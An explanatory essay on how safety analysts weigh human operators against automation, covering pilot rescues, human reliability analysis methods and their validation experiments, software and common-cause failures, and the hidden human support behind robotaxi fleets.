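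In October 2008, the people on board Qantas Flight 72 needed rescuing from the automation. The Airbus A330 had three units that measured, among other things, the angle at which the wing met the air, and one began sending false spikes. The flight computers were designed to ignore a spike by using a stored value for 1.2 seconds, but the designers had not allowed for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. At 37,000 feet, the computers pushed the nose down so sharply that people hit the ceiling.

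The pilots returned to their altitude within 20 seconds. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, and again they recovered. The captain flew by hand instead of switching to the second autopilot so that he could respond faster to a third dive. He distrusted his own display and used the first officer's. The aircraft landed at Learmonth in Western Australia with 12 people seriously injured and no deaths.

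In this case, it is harder to say what would have happened without the crew. The aircraft lost only a few hundred feet in each dive, in part because the pilots pulled out of it, and an investigator would have to work out what the computers would have done next. Both flights count as rescues, but what matters for safety credit is what would have happened without the crew, and that is clear only for United 232.

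Sarter and colleagues found the 14 cases mainly in an FAA database of lessons learned and among the winners of pilots' union awards for airmanship. They chose flights with good outcomes and deliberately left the crews' errors out of the analysis. These choices make sense for a catalogue of what pilots can do, but the cases cannot show how often pilots succeed, because they exclude crews who tried something equally clever and died.

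Some of the omitted errors were serious. American Airlines Flight 1400 is on the list because its crew landed safely with an engine on fire and landing gear that had at first failed to extend. Investigators found that the crew had prolonged the fire by interrupting an emergency checklist for nonessential tasks. On Air Transat Flight 236, which glided to the Azores in 2001 after running out of fuel, the crew had earlier pumped fuel towards a leak.

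On half of the flights, extra pilots also happened to be on board and helped. Qantas Flight 32, an A380 that had an engine explode in 2010, had five pilots in the cockpit, and they still took about 50 minutes to work through the warnings. Cases like this don't show what the usual crew of two would have achieved, let alone a crew of one.

The team also compared three of the rescued flights it studied, all of which had lost both engines, with two flights that ended badly. The crews of the rescued flights communicated well and stayed calm. On a Tunisian airliner that ran out of fuel in 2005, one pilot began to pray, and 16 of the 39 people on board died. But anyone who rates a crew's calm or teamwork already knows how the flight ended, which can influence the rating. The five emergencies also differed in difficulty, since some crews lost power near cruising height and others just after take-off.

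In the other bad case, TransAsia Flight 235 crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine lost thrust and the pilots shut down the one that still worked. Forty-three people died. A machine that left the good engine running would have done better. A fair count of what pilots contribute has to include this flight as well as United 232.

### Counting the saves of a machine

Automation also saves people, and those rescues deserve the same scrutiny. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system in its F-16 fighters. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. In one of these cases, made public by a cockpit video released in 2016,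 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover.

These saves are more convincing than most human ones because the system acts so late. To avoid interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose, it waits until almost the last moment at which a pull-up can still work. By then, a pilot who was going to recover would normally have started. An activation counts as a save only if the pilot would not have recovered in time. To judge this, an investigator can extend the recorded path to see where it meets the ground, and can ask the pilot whether he was conscious, disoriented or about to pull up anyway.

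The recording also favors the machine in any comparison, because a pilot who sees the mountain ten seconds earlier leaves only an ordinary turn in the data. An analyst who simply counted the recorded saves would credit the machine with more of them than pilots, even if pilots avoided the ground thousands of times for each time the machine had to act.

Estimating the system's reliability, like estimating a crew's, requires counting failures as well as saves. An analyst needs to know which crashes the system should have prevented but did not, and what harm its unnecessary pull-ups caused, if any. Qantas 72 shows that a computer can take control without good reason. As with the emergency brake in tight curves, the system's record also depends on the people operating it. Pilots avoid nearly all the terrain themselves, so the record does not show how well the system would fly without them.

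### Watching ordinary flights

Rescues are rare, so other researchers study what crews do on ordinary flights. American Airlines' safety department observed and interviewed its pilots and reported in 2021 that on 42% of flights, pilots had to adapt standard procedures because of weather, air traffic control or technical problems. That is about twice the share of flights with a malfunction in the earlier FAA figures, but a higher share would be expected because the airline also counted problems with weather and air traffic control.

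For *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues at NASA sent airline pilots a survey about a flight, a cheaper method than putting observers in cockpits. In November 2024, they presented the first results, from groups of 25 and 65 pilots. Few flights had gone exactly as originally planned, and pilots routinely anticipated changes and adjusted to them.

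Interviews provide examples of such anticipation. In one study that Sarter and colleagues describe, a crew heard that controllers were delaying traffic and worked out in advance that they could circle for 20 to 25 minutes before having to divert. Another pilot listened in on the flight attendants' calls and learned early that a passenger was ill.

NASA researchers have also studied why so few flights keep exactly to their published arrival routes. More than 40% of the deviations that pilots reported to a safety database were intentional, often because of traffic or a change of runway. However, pilots choose which deviations to report, so the share across all flights may be quite different.

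None of these figures measures how many accidents were prevented. A computer could have calculated how long the crew could circle, and the passenger's illness did not endanger the aircraft. Designers can use the 42% to see how often a machine that can only follow the standard procedure would get stuck or need help. That is useful to know before removing the pilot, but an analyst could use the surveys in a fault tree only if they also recorded failed adaptations.

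## How human error probabilities are calculated

Every human action in a fault tree needs a probability, but analysts seldom have enough records of successes and failures to calculate one directly. Instead, they use human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how often they will. The best-known methods come from nuclear power, where analysts use them to assess control-room crews.

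Most methods follow roughly the same order. The analyst breaks the task into steps and asks how a person could get each one wrong, for example by overlooking an alarm or turning the wrong switch. Each possible error has a base probability, which applies under good conditions. The analyst adjusts this probability for performance-shaping factors, conditions such as time pressure, training or display quality that make errors more or less likely. The analyst then considers whether someone would notice the error and correct it in time (recovery), and allows for dependence between failures.

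The VDI press release *Quantitative Bewertung menschlichen Handelns im technischen Umfeld* (2017) describes two approaches in Part 2 of VDI 4006, the guideline that the VDI committee recommends for autonomous systems. A task-based assessment estimates how reliably people carry out tasks as designed, while a situation-based assessment covers the influence of their own goals and attitudes. Most well-known methods are task-based, but CAHR, which was used to produce Sträter's figures for goal-oriented behaviour, is an exception.

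### A worked example: cooling a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a method called IDHEAS-ECA in 2019. Hunter, Pan and colleagues use it in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* to analyse an emergency in a pressurised-water reactor. The reactor normally passes its heat to steam generators, large vessels in which water boils. In the example, the plant loses its outside power supply and the reactor shuts down, but all the pumps that should refill the steam generators fail. The fuel still gives off heat, so the operators have to pump water straight into the reactor's cooling circuit and let it out through relief valves, which engineers call "feed and bleed". The analyst wants to know how likely the operators are to start this too late to save the reactor core.

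IDHEAS-ECA divides mental and physical errors into five types:

| Type of failure | Base probability | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not noticing the problem** | 0.0001 | × 30, because two sets of alarms compete for attention | 0.003 |
| **Misunderstanding it** | 0.001 | None, because crews train for this emergency | 0.001 |
| **Making the wrong decision** | – | Left out, because the procedure prescribes what to do | – |
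| **Carrying out the action wrongly** | 0.0001 | None, because it takes only a few switches | 0.0001 |
| **Poor coordination between teams** | – | Left out, because one crew does everything | – |

The probability of at least one of these errors is:

**P(error) = 1 − (1 − 0.003) × (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0041**

A crew can also do everything right but too slowly. Hunter and colleagues assume that it has 20 minutes from the moment the water falls to the level given in the procedure, and that half of all crews need no more than five. Since some crews are much slower, they describe the times with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the slow side. If 95% of crews finish within ten minutes, the chance of taking more than 20 is about 0.0005. The total is then:

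**P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.0041) × (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0046**

In other words, crews would fail in about one of every 220 such emergencies. Hunter and colleagues round the result to 0.004.

This figure depends on a few judgements. The analyst chooses the factor of 30 by counting competing signals, and Hunter and colleagues admit that the rules for counting them need to be more specific. Without that factor, the total would be about 0.0017, well under half the original. The assumed spread of times matters even more. If 95% of crews finished within 15 minutes instead of ten, the chance of running out of time would rise to 0.02 and the total to about 0.024, five times the original.

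If another set of pumps might still refill the steam generators, the crew may put off feed and bleed while it tries to get them working. For this case, Hunter and colleagues include the risk of a wrong decision and adjust for conflicting goals and stress, which raises the probability of failure to about 0.04. The NRC's standard plant models previously used a single industry average of 0.02 for nearly all such emergencies. That average is about four times the new estimate for the simple case and half the new estimate for the hard one.

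### Where the base values come from

Many base values come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain, who had worked on it since the 1960s, published it with Henry Guttmann in 1983 as a handbook for nuclear control rooms. Measurements were scarce, so much of the handbook is based on expert judgement. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that analysts still use its numbers, including for other industries and much newer technology.

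THERP takes a lot of work, so Swain also produced a shorter version called ASEP. An analyst using ASEP reads the chance of a wrong diagnosis from a curve, according to the time available, and adds the chance of carrying out the response wrongly. Sträter condenses ASEP into five typical values:

| Task and conditions | Human error probability |
|---|---|
| Simple, frequent task in a familiar situation, with little stress | 0.001 |
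| Complex, frequent task in a familiar situation, with little stress and enough time | 0.01 |
| More complex, regular task in an unfamiliar situation, with high stress and little time | 0.1 |
| More complex, rare task in an unfamiliar situation, with high stress or little time | 0.3 |
| Highly complex or very rare task in an unfamiliar situation, with very high stress and very little time | about 1 |

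Rough values like these are useful for screening. The analyst puts them into the fault tree first, sees which human actions affect the result, and studies only those in detail.

The choice of row can determine whether an automated car appears to need its driver. The first row seems to fit someone who drives every day, for whom braking for an obstacle is a simple, frequent task. If the car normally does the braking and the driver must step in once a year, without warning, the fourth row is more realistic. The risk reduction credited to the driver then falls from a thousandfold to about threefold, so an analyst who uses the everyday driving value for a fallback operator overrates the person by a factor of 300.

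SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC has used for years, starts with a base error rate, one for thinking and another for acting, and multiplies it by up to eight performance-shaping factors. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of these multipliers back to THERP, so a newer method can still depend on judgements from 1983. The last of the five steps in the NRC's guidance sets a minimum error probability, and the analyst may not go below it however good the conditions are.

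The NRC developed IDHEAS-ECA partly because analysts were using HRA in situations the older methods did not cover, such as reactor shutdowns and emergencies that require portable equipment. The NRC also based the method's probabilities and weights on more data, including results from operators' simulator training. The data fill 27 tables, but many of these values remain uncertain because few observations support them.

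### A second person and a second chance

Suppose two operators each miss an alarm once in 100 times. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 times, but two people who share a room and a display are seldom independent. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the second failure probability, where P is the value for a person working alone:

| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | If P = 0.01 | Both fail |
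|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | P | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Low** | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| **Moderate** | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| **High** | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

If an analyst chooses "low" dependence, the second person's failure probability is at least one in 20, even if that person hardly ever makes a mistake when working alone. With "high" dependence, it is at least one in two. The formulas also apply when one crew gets two chances to act.

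These limits prevent analysts from multiplying several small human error probabilities until an accident looks impossible. But they depend on the label the analyst chose rather than on what the second person would see. In newer guidance for IDHEAS, the NRC has analysts first check whether two failures are related. If they are, the analyst can work out how the first changes the conditions for the second and adjust the performance-shaping factors to match.

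### What the calculation leaves out

A task-based method estimates how often people fail to do what they are supposed to do. In the reactor example, the crew either starts feed and bleed in time or fails to. The analysis includes another way of saving the core only if the analyst thought of it beforehand and gave it a separate event in the tree. An analyst could have calculated how often DC-10 crews make mistakes with the checklist for a failed engine, but would have had no entry for steering with the engines, as the crew of United 232 did.

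Some analysts also leave out recovery that their method would let them include. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, found that some did so simply because they preferred a more cautious result. This is sensible when judging whether a plant is safe enough, because pessimism about the operators leads to better equipment. It is no longer cautious when a designer uses the same number to decide whether to replace the operators, because the pessimism then favours the machine even though nobody has shown that the machine is safer.

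Guglielmi, Paolucci and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Human Barriers in Human Reliability Analysis*, tried to correct this imbalance. They argue that SPAR-H and HEART, another widely used method, usually neglect what workers actively do to prevent errors. Their own method treats human strengths as safety barriers that lower the error probability, and they tested it at an energy company's logistics hub. Five judges (three professors and two doctoral students) chose which strengths to include. But one of the questions for scoring a worker is whether the person follows the safety rules for the task, so someone who invents a good solution outside the rules could get a lower score.

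Other gaps in the calculation make people look more reliable than they are. The 0.0046 in the reactor example is the probability of a failure to act, so it excludes errors of commission, such as switching off a working pump. The TransAsia pilots who shut down their good engine made this kind of error. An analyst has to add each such action as a separate event.

The causes of poor performance may also lie outside the control room. Hunter and colleagues made no adjustment for unfamiliarity because operators routinely train for the emergency. If managers later cut that training, the calculation will be out of date even though nothing in the control room has changed. SPAR-H has factors for training and working practices, but an analyst who rates them from a plant's written procedures may miss what happens in practice.

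### Comparing the predictions with real crews

Two large experiments tested whether analysts can predict what crews do. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports the first, which took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled a simple and a complicated version of two accidents, a burst steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research institutes predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the people who evaluated their performance had not seen the predictions.

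The analysts disagreed widely, although they all had the same detailed description. Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining estimates typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and about ten for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently pessimistic or optimistic, so a regulator cannot ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular method.

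On the hardest tasks, many teams expected too much of the crews. When the radiation indicators failed as well, seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator as required. Every crew failed another task, for which a team using ASEP had predicted a failure probability of 0.025. The team had assumed that operators had nothing left to diagnose once they were in the right procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps, and they did so in different ways.

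For the loss of feedwater, the analysts erred in the other direction. In the complicated version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, so the display would never show the condition that the procedure gave for starting feed and bleed. Of the ten crews with usable data, seven had not started feed and bleed when the steam generators ran dry, but all seven then started it in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence rules and tended to predict that this second chance would be harder than the first. The NRC explains that they had focused on what stayed the same, such as the crew and the procedure, and had paid too little attention to the new information that crews receive as an accident develops.

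This second result is closer to what the VDI committee describes. The analysts underestimated both how often people would need to recover and how well they could do it. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities might get a reasonable total from two wrong numbers, but that total would be a poor guide to design because it would hide both the misleading display and the crews' ability to recover from it.

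A count of successes can include crews that performed poorly. Two of the three crews that started feed and bleed before the steam generators ran dry did so because they had let the reactor's pressure rise too high, which happened to meet another condition for starting it. The experiment counted both as successes, although the experts who watched them rated their performance as poor.

The second experiment used the training simulator of an American nuclear plant, with four crews of five operators. Nine teams of analysts made predictions, this time after visiting the plant, watching a crew train and interviewing the trainers. At least two teams used each method, so the researchers could see how much depended on the analyst. Here is how the crews did:

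| Task | Crews that failed | Difficulty, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Respond to a loss of cooling water for equipment and pump seals** | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| **Deal with a burst tube after a loss of feedwater** | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| **Start feed and bleed after a loss of feedwater** | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| **Deal with a burst tube and no further complications** | 0 of 3 | Easy |

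Liao and colleagues report that, for most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less. Many teams again underestimated the hardest task. When the NRC compared the teams' explanations, it found that teams sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons. One team might blame a difficult diagnosis and another a difficult action, and a designer would make different improvements in each case.

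The analysts did better at ranking, and most correctly separated the hard tasks from the easy ones. HRA can therefore show designers where crews will need help even when the probabilities are unreliable. The American predictions were also somewhat closer together than the international ones, but some analysts had taken part in both studies and may have learned from the first.

Neither experiment could test the very low probabilities that analysts assign to easy tasks. If crews fail at a task 5% of the time, there is an almost even chance that 14 crews in a row will succeed. The NRC calculated that 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with any failure probability from about 0.0001 to 0.13. This range includes both the 0.0046 from the reactor example and a value 20 times higher.

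A difference of this size can determine whether a designer chooses a person or automation. Suppose a designer can replace a supervisor with a device that fails 3% of the times it has to act. If one analyst estimates the supervisor's failure probability at 1% and another at 10%, the first estimate supports keeping the supervisor and the second supports the device. Teams in these experiments often differed by that much when analyzing the same crew in the same emergency. An analyst who reports only one of the two estimates hides the fact that HRA can't establish whether the supervisor or the device is more reliable.

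### Using HRA for automated systems

Nuclear operators are unusually good subjects for HRA because they hold licences, follow detailed procedures and train regularly in simulators. In *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) summarise a meeting of 30 specialists who compared such operators with car drivers. The specialists concluded that the operators' average behaviour may be fairly simple to describe, but that drivers vary greatly with age, experience and country. An error probability estimated for a trained crew is therefore a poor guide to the errors of someone new to a partly automated car.

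Skogstad and colleagues examined human reliability analysis for systems that include artificial intelligence. The older methods have no performance-shaping factor for AI. An analyst can treat it as part of the display, as a source of complexity or as something operators need training for, but nobody set the multipliers with AI in mind. If the system continues to learn after the analysis, its behaviour and the way people work with it will change.

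A bigger problem is that a person's reliability may change while the task on paper stays the same. Skogstad and colleagues expect operators to rely on a good AI system more and more, until they are slow to take control or no longer notice that they should. Supervision fits well into human reliability analysis, but they warn that analysts could easily overestimate the reliability of people who rarely have to act. If an analyst measures how quickly operators respond in their first week and uses that value for the life of the system, the result will not reflect this decline. Skogstad and colleagues suggest simulating how the person and the situation change over time instead of assigning one fixed probability.

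Better data on operators would also help, and modern control rooms need data of their own. A Chinese draft standard, CESS's *核电厂人因事件中人员失误分析方法* (2026) ("Method for analysing personnel errors in human-factor events at nuclear power plants"), sets out how to collect information about operator errors, interview the people involved and record the results in a common format. It covers normal operation and simulator training, in plants with digital controls as well as older ones. If many plants recorded errors in the same way, analysts could compare digital control rooms with the kind Swain wrote his handbook for. But the draft deals with errors, and to calculate a probability, analysts also need the number of times crews did the same task correctly.

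## How automation comes to look safer than it is

The estimated probability of machine failure often looks more solid than that of human error, because engineers can test a thousand identical brakes but not a thousand identical drivers. The machine estimate can still be far too low. Analysts may leave out some of the ways the machine can fail, treat backups as independent when they would fail together, or credit the machine with work that people do.

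### Outside the design range

Cook, Simpson and colleagues, in *Three laws good*, describe how developers end up automating the easy part of a job. Their example is software that steers a vessel with several control surfaces. If there are four surfaces and each can be working or jammed, there are 16 combinations, and someone has to specify, program and test the software for each. It is much cheaper to automate the case in which everything works and leave the rest to the operator. But after automation there are fewer operators, and they no longer steer the vessel every day. This weakens the argument, which developers may make, that operators used to steer it without problems.

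When an analysis covers only the conditions the software was designed for, the software's failure rate reflects only the easy cases. Cook and colleagues also criticise the "time at risk" argument that the person's part is negligible because the automation is in control nearly all the time. A small share of the time can contain most of the risk. Suppose a driverless shuttle has an accident on one in a million trips within its design range. One trip in 1,000 takes it outside that range, and one in 100 of those ends in an accident. The true rate is about 11 accidents per million trips, but an analysis limited to the design range counts only one.

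A driverless car is supposed to detect that it is leaving its design range and bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, write that a car can leave that range when the weather gets worse, an important part fails, or the software misjudges what is around the car. In the last case, the car may not detect that anything is wrong.

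Road works can also change a familiar road overnight. In November 2026, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. An analysis of ordinary freeway driving would provide little evidence of how automation performs in construction zones.

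### Faults that have no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by running many relays until some break, but software doesn't wear out. A software fault stays hidden until a particular input triggers it, and then it appears every time that input recurs. Often the program meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. Cook and colleagues quote Leveson's view that most safety problems with software come from its requirements rather than from coding errors.

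The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, in June 1996, because of navigation software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the value became too large for the format. The navigation computer shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

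A software fault, not a broken part, caused the Ariane 5 failure. The official inquiry found that the programme's engineers had designed for random hardware failures, so a computer that detected an error was meant to switch itself off and leave the work to its backup. The software's flight record would not have helped an analyst either, because the fault had never caused a failure on Ariane 4, although it was practically certain to cause one on Ariane 5's flight path. An analyst who enters a failure rate for the hardware and nothing for the software in effect assumes that the software never fails.

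### What a clean record can prove

An analyst can try to measure the failure rate of the whole machine by operating it. If it fails with probability p on each mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than:

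**3 ÷ n**

The same rule works for hours, flights or any other kind of trial. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company says that its fleet of 3,000 vehicles drives over four million miles a week, which gives an idea of how long such a proof would take:

| Claim | Record needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| **One failure in a million miles** | 3 million miles | 5 days at 4 million miles a week |
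| **One failure in a hundred million miles** | 300 million miles | 17 months at 4 million miles a week |
| **One failure in a hundred million hours** | 300 million hours | 11 years for 3,000 machines running day and night |

A single machine would have to run for about 34,000 years to support the last claim. If one failure occurs during testing, the required distance rises from 300 million miles to about 474 million.

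The calculation also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Developers update their software far more often than every 17 months, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of miles. An engineer may be able to argue from the design that an update left most of the system unchanged, but the miles driven can't replace that argument. Likewise, when a fleet moves from city streets to freeways, not all of its old miles count towards a claim about its safety on freeways.

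After five million miles without a failure, the evidence rules out only failure rates higher than one per 1.7 million miles, though a short record doesn't mean that a machine is dangerous.

### Right on average

Many newer systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can list all the inputs on which such a system fails, so developers usually report an average score on a test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) show how an average can hide failures. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in sets of four close variants. They then tested 18 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on these questions.

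The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a group of repeated tries and variants of the same question, they averaged only 86%. They had solved every group at least once, so they could do the tasks, but not dependably. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

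Some drop in accuracy is expected when a system has to be right several times in a row. A system that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The two figures are consistent, but the lower one is closer to what a designer needs to know when the machine has to do the same task correctly every time. At 97%, a machine that does a task 1,000 times a day gets it wrong about 30 times a day.

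These percentages don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version at least one of five models had answered wrongly. The study also didn't test the models on driving a car or running a plant. But 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. That should concern a designer who wants such a model to interpret camera images.

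### Backups that fail together

A designer can add a second machine to catch the errors of the first. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But if one in 20 failures has a cause that affects both machines, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, which is 50 times as often. Adding a third machine with the same weakness would hardly help. Reliability engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and they are similar to the dependence between two human operators.

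All three hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232 failed together. Ariane 5 had two navigation computers, but the backup ran the same software on the same data, so it failed in the same way, a fraction of a second before the main one.

Having different people write the software helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran every version on the same million test cases. At least two versions failed in 1,255 of those cases, far more often than if the versions had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

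Learned systems can share a weakness through their training data. If two networks were trained on the same recordings, and these contain no overturned lorries, both may fail to recognise one. An analyst who multiplies their average error rates assumes that the second network is as accurate on the images the first got wrong as on the rest. Kelly and colleagues found that some kinds of question, especially visual ones, were hard for models from several companies, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

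A person can be a good backup because people tend to fail for different reasons than software does. But this advantage shrinks if the person sees the world only through the machine's cameras.

### Tasks nobody listed

Human-factors researchers call the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else the "substitution myth". A taxi driver's job description covers steering, braking and finding the way, but drivers also wake passengers who have fallen asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports that Ditto Kasendar was riding home from a birthday party in a robotaxi, and the next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

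Leaving other tasks out of the analysis is more serious. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting the work of emergency responders, even though they may reduce many of the risks of human driving. An analyst who compares only crashes would miss the harm caused by delaying an ambulance.

The best-known case is a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and, as programmed, tried to pull over, driving the car about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

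A driver who had just seen a person disappear in front of the car would probably have kept it still and got out to look. Drivers don't need to be told to do this, but someone had to specify it for the robotaxi. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, its engineers would have needed at least 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out that rate, and the fleet had driven only about five million without anyone at the wheel.

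When a driverless Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the service still needed a person to do some of the unlisted parts of a driver's job. The NTSB reports that the car braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student had minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### The people behind driverless cars

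Few passengers would have guessed how much human help Cruise's cars received. A month after the Cruise collision, *The New York Times* reported that the company had about 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle, and that they stepped in to help a car every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he then asked the road-safety agency NHTSA to investigate.

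In its letter to the senator, Waymo calls the number of requests a trade secret and says it isn't material to how well the system performs. The company does disclose that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, and that the fleet makes more than 400,000 trips a week. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or a little under two minutes per trip. If an answer takes 30 seconds, they could give an average of at most three or four answers per trip. The real number is probably much lower, since agents spend part of their shifts waiting, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

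The companies argue that remote staff help cars make progress but aren't needed to keep them safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says if nobody responded to a lorry's request, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo's agents can check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion.

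Many requests probably have little to do with safety, so even a complete count wouldn't show how much remote staff contribute to it. As with pilots' interventions, an analyst would need to know what would have happened without the help. Markey's office goes too far in suggesting that frequent help would by itself undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. But without logs of what was asked, what the agent answered and what the car then did, no outsider can check the companies' argument either.

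One published case shows that a remote assistance agent's answer can affect safety. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

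Markey's office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for this kind of question. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but this car asked about the bus because its software needed help interpreting the scene. The agent was in Michigan, so the office's concerns about staff in the Philippines don't explain the error.

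Remote assistance can also become a common cause of failure. Seventy agents for 3,000 cars is one agent for every 43 cars, which works as long as few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights and asked staff to confirm what to do. The company said the spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that such malfunctions, along with traffic jams on the Fourth of July, led to public scrutiny in the city. An analyst who assumes an average response time would miss an event in which nearly every car has to wait.

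Remote agents are only some of the people involved. Correa-Jullian and colleagues describe a generic robotaxi service in which a maintenance crew checks the tyres, windscreen and battery before each shift, and the manufacturer calibrates the sensors. Operators in a control centre call emergency services after an incident and send a team to recover a stranded car. The researchers include these people in their analysis as safety barriers. In its letter, Waymo also mentions mechanics, electricians, service specialists and security staff.

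The same letter credits the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its automated system, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The staff who maintain and assist the cars also contributed to that record. A manufacturer that uses it to predict the safety of a privately owned car assumes that owners will maintain their sensors as carefully as a professional crew does, and that someone will respond when the car needs help.

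### What machines do better

Waymo argues that its system eliminates distraction, fatigue and impairment. This is a real advantage over human drivers, and a safety analysis should credit it, but the people who support the system can still get tired. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts by day or night, and one of Waymo's typical shifts runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Both companies have fatigue programmes, and Waymo points out that its agents' tasks are short and easy to hand over. An analysis should still include these workers' fatigue wherever a wrong answer from them could cause harm.

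Machines can also improve across a whole fleet at once, faster than the same number of people could be retrained. Five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin on that January morning, and correcting one of them would not have changed the other four. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

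One software update can be applied to the whole fleet because the cars share the fault, but the first update may not be enough. Besides the January incident, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March. The agent's wrong answer in January also shows that a software update may leave part of the problem in place. Fleet-wide learning justifies crediting a machine with an improvement only after data from the updated fleet show it.

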